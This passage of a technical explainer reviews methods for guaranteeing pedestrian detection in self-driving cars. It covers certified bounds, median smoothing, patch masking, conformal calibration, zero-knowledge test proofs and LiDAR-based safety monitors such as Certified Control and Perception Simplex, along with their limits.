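The experiments reflect this. Liu and colleagues attacked the detectors with a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that does most harm. They treat a small gap between the certified minimum IoU and the IoU under attack as a sign of an accurate bound. For the largest YOLO11 and noise of one grey level, the gap averaged 0.49. Most of the certified minimums were at least 0.5 and no IoU can exceed 1, so a gap this large implies that the attack often pushed the IoU far below the certified minimum, which could not happen if that minimum were a true worst-case bound.

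The guarantee can also fail to cover ordinary changes, such as making every pixel one grey level brighter. The resulting image is inside the perturbation set, but independent random noise will practically never produce it. A certificate for one photograph does not cover any other pedestrian.

The theorem holds for any source of independent random images, so engineers could in principle sample something more useful than noise. If they drew random simulated scenes with a pedestrian 26 to 30 metres away, the ranges in Z would be far too wide, because the pedestrian could be almost anywhere in the image, but the simple test would still work. If the detector covered the pedestrian in all 688 scenes sampled, engineers could be 99.9% confident that it covers at least 99% of the pedestrians the simulator produces. Reducing the limit to one miss in a million would take about 6.9 million scenes without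 a miss.

### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) offers protection against an attacker, but only for a modified detector. This detector makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the original detector on all of them and returns the median of each box coordinate. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining. An average would not give the same protection, because a single extreme result can move it any distance, while the median moves far only if many results do.

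Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and measure the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. If this size is at most ε, the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the results on the original image, namely

*Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)*

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

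In the running example, the pedestrian's feet are 50 rows below the horizon. Suppose the bottom edge of her box is 48 rows below the horizon at the 16th percentile of the noisy copies and 53 rows below at the 84th. No attack of size σ can bring the smoothed edge closer than 48 rows to the horizon, so she never appears more than 31.3 metres away. That two-row error is well within the monitor's tolerance of four rows. If the detector fails to detect her in more than 16% of the copies, there is no useful limit on the error, and so no certificate.

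This guarantee suits a braking monitor because it limits each edge separately and, apart from a small sampling error, covers every attack up to the stated size. But these attacks are small. In a 640 by 640 image, an attack of size 1 can change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or every value by about a quarter of a grey level.

The certificate also applies only if the car actually uses the smoothed detector. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images per second, the car would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. Certifying larger attacks requires more noise, so the detector has to find people in noisier images. Keeping the noise low would instead require many more copies. Liu and colleagues calculate that certifying an attack six times as large as σ would take about 3.9 billion copies, because the certificate then depends on results that occur about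 once in a billion copies.

Designing the network to be less sensitive would avoid most of this computation. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the SSD detector from layers that strictly limit how much a change in the image can grow as it passes through the network. The limit holds by construction, so there is no need to compute ranges for a million neurons. Similar designs provide certificates for image classifiers, but Lébé and colleagues provide none for their detector. They explain that IoU matching, NMS and the calculation of box positions make such guarantees difficult, and they left the part of the network that positions the boxes unconstrained. Their design made the detector harder to attack, but they describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage.

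### Patches that hide people

An attacker in the street can print a pattern and wear it or stick it on a wall, but can't adjust every pixel. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range has a size of about 17 by the measure above, so a certificate for small changes spread over the image doesn't cover it.

Certified defences against such patches, such as ObjectSeeker, typically rely on masking. They run the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different region blacked out, and pool the boxes. The regions overlap so that wherever a patch of limited size lies, at least one mask covers it completely, and the attacker cannot influence that copy. If, for every possible position of the patch, the detector finds the pedestrian in a copy that hides the patch, no pattern of that size can make her disappear.

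This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for detectors of any size. It also covers every pattern an attacker could print. But the property covers only one person in one image and a patch up to a fixed size, and it doesn't prevent a patch from creating ghost objects. Pooling boxes from many copies can also add false alarms. Distant pedestrians are the hardest to protect. At 30 metres, the pedestrian in the running example is 17 pixels wide, so a mask that covers a 20-pixel patch on her coat also covers most or all of her.

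### Margins calibrated on other pedestrians

Conformal methods can give a guarantee that covers people who are not in the engineers' images. They measure how far the detector's boxes fall short on labelled images, then enlarge all future boxes by a margin based on those measurements. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) develops a version for complete detectors.

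Suppose engineers have n labelled images that they didn't use for training. For a margin λ, let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on image i, for example the share of its objects that the enlarged boxes fail to contain. The engineers choose the smallest margin for which

*(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α*

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. The extra 1 comes from assuming the worst possible loss on the new image. With 999 images of one pedestrian each and an α of 0.05, the enlarged boxes must contain all but at most 49 of the pedestrians.

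This method works for any network and requires no model of what pedestrians look like. It assumes the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same source. The margin is based on the detector's actual errors, so it is usually much smaller than the worst-case enlargement factor, which must cover every error that a given IoU allows.

A margin can't help if the detector draws no box. Andéol and colleagues therefore first lower the confidence threshold until the detector returns enough boxes, and then calibrate the margin. They calibrate it at a slightly stricter threshold than the detector will use, which keeps the guarantee valid even though both steps use the same images.

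They used 2,500 COCO images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With a target loss of 5%, a detector called DETR gave these results:

| Loss | Measured loss | Average increase in box area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objects not fully contained | 4.9% | 58% |
| Share of object area left uncovered | 5.1% | 6% |

Covering area is much easier to guarantee than containment but less useful for braking, because a detector could miss one pedestrian in 20 entirely and still meet the guarantee if it covered all the others. DETR also had to keep an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image to have enough. The COCO photographs in Liu and colleagues' experiment contained about five objects each, so many of these boxes are probably duplicates or false alarms.

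### Why an average can fail distant pedestrians

Suppose 90% of the pedestrians in the calibration images are close to the camera, and the enlarged boxes contain 99% of them. The other 10% are about 30 metres away, and the boxes contain only 59% of those. Overall, the boxes contain 95% of pedestrians, so the detector meets a target failure rate of 5%, even though its boxes fail to contain 41% of pedestrians at the distance where the car has to decide whether to brake.

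A margin proportional to the size of the box could easily be too small for distant pedestrians if it is chosen to suit mostly nearby ones, because an error of two pixels is 3.5% of a pedestrian's height at 30 metres but only 1.2% at 10 metres.

Empty images can also hide failures. Andéol and colleagues average the loss over all images, counting an image without objects as zero. If 90% of a car's calibration images show no pedestrian, a detector could meet the 5% target while failing completely on half of the images that show one.

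Andéol and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can still choose a better group to average over. For example, they could calibrate only on pedestrians between 26 and 30 metres away, then apply the resulting margin to every box. The guarantee would cover new pedestrians in that range, and the car wouldn't need to know anyone's true distance.

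The formula requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, so a target of 5% needs at least 19 such pedestrians and a target of one in a million needs 999,999. They also have to be independent, so 30 frames of the same woman crossing the road don't count as 30 pedestrians.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the box

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) make a statistical version of the argument for narrow proofs in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*. Many conformal methods first guarantee that a prediction is right and then choose decisions that are safe if it is. This is stricter than necessary, because a decision can be safe even when the prediction is wrong. Bao and colleagues instead calibrate the safety of the decisions directly. For each calibration example, they find the lowest level of caution at which every decision still allowed is safe. They then set the level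 high enough to make all allowed decisions safe in a chosen share of the examples.

One of their tests used a small YOLO11 network on COCO images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic-related objects. The decision was how many of up to 100 boxes to keep, starting with the most confident. The decision counted as safe for an object if at least one kept box had the right class and covered at least 60% of the object's labelled box. The target was to be safe for 90% of objects.

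| Method | Objects covered | Average boxes kept | Share of image inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calibration | 90.0% | 12.4 | 38% |
| Baseline that allows for the largest prediction error | 95.2% | 82.8 | 58% |

Direct calibration met the target with far fewer boxes, which supports guaranteeing only what the next component needs. But a braking monitor needs a different guarantee, because a box that leaves out the lowest 40% of a pedestrian at 30 metres makes her appear to be 55 metres away.

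Bao and colleagues also excluded objects that fill less than 0.1% of the image. The pedestrian in the running example fills just under 0.1% of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, and a smaller share of a wider one, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to her.

The baseline kept 100 boxes in at least half of the images but still covered only 95% of objects. The network may therefore have drawn no adequate box for roughly one object in 20, which no choice of threshold could fix.

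### Proof of a test result

A regulator may want evidence that a detector passed an agreed test, while the manufacturer wants to keep the detector's outputs secret. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

In this scheme, an authority issues a set of labelled images and the required scores. The car runs its detector on the images, then proves whether the detector's boxes meet the requirements. In each image, enough of the boxes must match real objects, and the detector must find enough of the objects, including every object marked as safety-critical. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the boxes.

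The trial used five images with 20 objects. The detector returned 16 boxes, 15 of them correct, but it found only four of the five safety-critical objects, so it failed. The car took 87 milliseconds to prepare and generate the proof on a graphics processor, and checking the proof took another 20 milliseconds.

The scheme is this fast because it proves only that the score follows from the boxes, not that the boxes came from the detector. The correct labels are among the public inputs to the proof, so a dishonest manufacturer could submit them as detections. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a car could supply favourable inputs, and suggest using secure hardware to show that the detector ran. A cryptographic proof of the whole network's computation would also work, but they report that an earlier system needed 20 to 30 seconds to do this for one image classifier.

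Even with an honest manufacturer, the proof certifies only a test score, so it has all the limits of one. A manufacturer could still use it alongside the other methods, for example to show that a conformal margin met its target on a regulator's images.

The table compares these guarantees with exact verification:

| Method | What varies | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Every image in a small perturbation set | The property holds for all of them | The detector is small enough, and the label is right |
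| Three-stage sampling | Random noise on one photograph | The detector finds the object in at least 98% of images, with 98% confidence | Real noise resembles the sampled noise |
| Median smoothing | Any change to one image up to a total size | Each edge of the box stays within a known range, with high confidence | The car uses the smoothed detector |
| Masking | The pattern and position of a patch in one image | The patch can't hide the object | The patch is no larger than the stated limit |
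| Conformal margins | New images | The expected share of objects that the boxes fail to contain is at most α | New images come from the same source as the calibration images |
| Direct calibration of decisions | New objects above a minimum size | The decision is safe for at least a chosen share of objects on average | New objects come from the same source as the calibration objects |
| Cryptographic proof of a test | Nothing, because the test images are fixed | The submitted boxes earn the reported result | The boxes came from the detector |

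## Could the monitor do without the network?

All the guarantees so far concern the detector. An alternative is to design the safety monitor to work without a neural network, which removes the need to prove anything about one. The monitor can have its own obstacle detector, simple enough to analyse by hand, or it can require the main system to supply evidence that the road is clear. Researchers have built both designs around LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses in many directions and measures the distance to whatever reflects each one.

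### Evidence instead of perception

Daniel Jackson and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They think a monitor that does its own perception can't meet all three requirements.

Falling snow makes it hard for the monitor to do without the network, because some laser pulses bounce off flakes close to the car. If the monitor brakes whenever more than a fixed share of the lidar points are too close, a low threshold will make it stop for snow on an empty road, and a high one will make it miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes flakes from obstacles would help, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

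The solution in *Certified Control* relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main system can use any software, including neural networks, to select LiDAR points that show a clear road. It sends them to the monitor in a certificate, along with the action it proposes. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the main system can choose points but can't invent them. To continue straight ahead, the certificate must meet three conditions:

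- **Distance:** every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit. The monitor measures gaps after projecting all the points onto an upright plane at the stopping distance.

A pulse that returns from beyond the stopping distance has crossed the space in between without hitting anything. If enough of these pulses are close together, any obstacle larger than the gaps between them would have blocked at least one. The main system can therefore leave snowflake points out of the certificate. If it mistakenly leaves out the points from a person, the certificate has a hole there and fails the density check.

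An earlier version of *Certified Control* gives an example of a gap limit that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that longer distance, it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Both widths correspond to a gap of about half a degree. At 30 metres the gap is 28 cm wide, so the half-metre-wide pedestrian in the running example couldn't fit within it.

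### What the certificate proof covers

The monitor's program is 32 lines long, and the researchers proved by hand that it checks the conditions correctly. To show that the conditions rule out large obstacles, they used a fact about points on a line. If the outermost points are within δ of the line's ends and neighbouring points are at most δ apart, every stretch longer than δ contains a point. They proved this by hand too, and a program called Z3 confirmed it for every number of points from 3 to 99.

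The paper's limit on the height of an obstacle that could hide between LiDAR points seems slightly too low. The points form roughly horizontal rows. Let d be the largest allowed distance between the heights of neighbouring rows, and e the furthest a point may be from its row's height. The paper gives the limit as d + e. But the points in the upper row could all be e too high and those in the lower row e too low, which leaves a gap of d + 2e. If d is 10 cm and e is 2 cm, an obstacle 13 cm tall could fit between the rows, although the stated limit is 12 cm.

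The mistake is easy to correct, but Z3 did not check the step where it occurs, from points on a line to real obstacles. Even a 32-line program therefore needs a careful argument about what its output means on the road.

The code that filters snow and builds the certificate is 2,162 lines long, nearly 70 times as long as the monitor. Almost all of it belongs to two general-purpose libraries, and the researchers wrote only 98 lines. The ratio of main-system code to monitor code would probably be much larger if the main system used neural networks.

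### Confetti, cables and a bicycle

The researchers tested the certificates on a one-tenth-scale model race car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor correctly accepted a certificate that left out the confetti. Then they changed the main system so that it also filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The certificate now had a hole, and the monitor rejected it.

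The model car didn't sign its LiDAR points. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds, so signatures are unlikely to slow the monitor much.

Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extended the certificate to a whole scene in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*. The main system groups the LiDAR points into objects. The monitor checks that each object's points are close together and moving at similar velocities, that points cover the whole view, that road points are at ground level, and that no object is within stopping distance.

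They tried this in the CARLA simulator, including a scenario based on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. The monitor detected that the bicycle was too close and would have braked. But in the simulation, the main system had already separated the bicycle correctly from its surroundings. The test therefore showed that the distance check works, but it did not show that the certificate would catch a perception failure like the one in Tempe.

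### A laser detector simple enough to analyse

The MIT researchers considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception but decided it wasn't viable. Bansal, Kim and colleagues took this approach in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, with a detector that has to report only how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross. It doesn't have to identify the obstacle. As with the bottom edge of a bounding box in a camera image, only errors that overestimate the distance need a strict limit.

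They analysed an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. The LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a slightly different angle. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest laser and computes the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. The slope is about 0° along a flat road and 90° up a wall. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one line to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

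Let H be the height of the sensor and ξ the downward angle of one laser. The beam hits an upright surface at distance D at a height of

*h = H − D tan ξ*

Suppose two neighbouring lasers hit the obstacle. The slope is 0° on the road before the obstacle, some angle α between 0° and 90° from the road to the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. It therefore changes first by α and then by 90° − α. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. The full theorem also covers obstacles that only one laser hits, which the algorithm detects if the slope is steep enough.

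The sensor in a public dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo has 64 lasers spread over 20 degrees. If the lasers were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 17 cm apart at 30 metres, so two would hit anything at least 33 cm tall. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the minimum height stays below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. An obstacle must also be at least about 17 cm wide at 75 metres, or 7 cm at 30 metres.

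They then tested the algorithm on 16 of Waymo's clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic check accepted 7,402 of the detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles. This is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes would be, because the same objects appear in successive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

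The test allowed the algorithm to overestimate distance by 10 cm plus 5%. At a range of 30 metres, that is 1.6 metres, which is less than the 2.3 metres to spare in the braking example.

### From detection range to a speed limit

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, combine this detector with Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A safety layer brakes if Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit. This guarantees that the car stops in time for stationary obstacles as long as it drives no faster than

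*v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL*

where D is the distance available for stopping, a is the braking deceleration and L is the response time. This is the running example's stopping-distance calculation, solved for the speed.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the researchers calculated a limit of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This implies their simulated sensor, which was coarser than Waymo's, leaves about 21 metres to stop. They assumed a response time of 0.01 seconds, although their worst-case timings add up to 0.048 seconds. Using 0.048 seconds instead lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. With the running example's half-second reaction and gentler braking, the limit would be about 47 km/h.

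The system was tested in 2,400 simulated runs in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. In some runs the vehicle was deleted from Apollo's output, and in others the car braked from the first moment, which is the best any system could do. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same. Above it, the car crashed more often when the detections were deleted.

These results agree with the theorem, but they don't include tests with pedestrians. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't apply to someone who walks into the car's path.

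*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to air taxis. The controller continually updates its estimate of how hard the vehicle can brake, and the speed limit changes accordingly. A car could do the same on wet roads.

### Where geometry is enough

The theorem about Depth Clustering has the same form as assumption A. Under stated conditions, the detector reports every object of at least a certain size within a certain range. The proof is short because of both the algorithm and the sensor. The point where a laser beam hits an upright surface follows from basic trigonometry, while a camera's image of a pedestrian does not. It doesn't matter whether the surface belongs to a wheelchair user or someone in a costume, as long as it is large enough and reflects the laser.

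The car needs a high-resolution LiDAR, and camera-only cars have no LiDAR at all. A simplified rule in the air-taxi paper guarantees detection if each side of an obstacle is at least twice as long as the gap between neighbouring pulses at that distance. With gaps of 0.32 degrees, roughly the vertical spacing of Waymo's sensor, the rule covers an object half a metre wide up to 45 metres away, but only up to 14 metres with gaps of one degree.

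**Low objects** are harder. A person lying in the road might be only 25 cm high. Two of the lasers in Waymo's sensor are certain to hit them only within about 23 metres, but the car in the running example needs 23.5 metres to stop, even if it reacts to a single detection.

Rain and fog can absorb pulses or reflect them too early. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would cut the Waymo sensor's 75 metres to 7.5 metres and 75 cm respectively. Since its lowest laser reaches the road 6.7 metres away, the guarantee would almost disappear in haze and completely in dense fog. The rule is probably much too pessimistic, because it considers only the light that the air removes. In clear weather, an echo weakens mainly because the light spreads out, and haze doesn't change that. Engineers would still need measurements before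 relying on a longer range.

Dark objects affect the two designs differently. If a surface absorbs the pulse, Depth Clustering receives no point from it and may miss the object. A certificate requires points from beyond the stopping distance, so the missing points leave a hole and the car stops. This is an advantage of requiring evidence that the road is clear instead of looking for obstacles. However, pulses aimed at the sky don't return either. Guajardo and colleagues represent them as points at infinite distance, so if the sensor can't tell an absorbed pulse from one that hit nothing, a very dark coat could look like open sky.

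**False alarms** are the main drawback of ignoring what an object is. A paper bag and a fallen rock of the same size leave the same hole in a certificate. The monitor also stops the car on a clear road if a bug prevents the main system from producing a valid certificate. In one simulated drive past an obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex braked slightly more than Apollo alone, but a single drive is little evidence of how it would behave on a busy street. A detector that uses only shape also can't distinguish a lamp post from a person waiting to cross, so the monitor has to treat them alike.

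**Signs and lane markings** have meaning only by convention, so geometry alone can't interpret them. *Certified Control* includes a lane certificate, in which the main system submits a camera image and its proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the image. On recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the monitor detected several incorrect lane lines but also failed when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings.

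Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line, so the researchers added a LiDAR check that the line is on the ground. On the model car, the check correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. But the monitor has to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground is, and the researchers have not formally verified any of the lane checks.

Engineers could reduce false alarms by letting a camera network cancel the braking when it recognises a paper bag. But the network could then also cancel the braking for a pedestrian. To rule that out, engineers would have to prove that the network never mistakes a person in the car's path for something harmless, which again requires describing what people look like to a camera.
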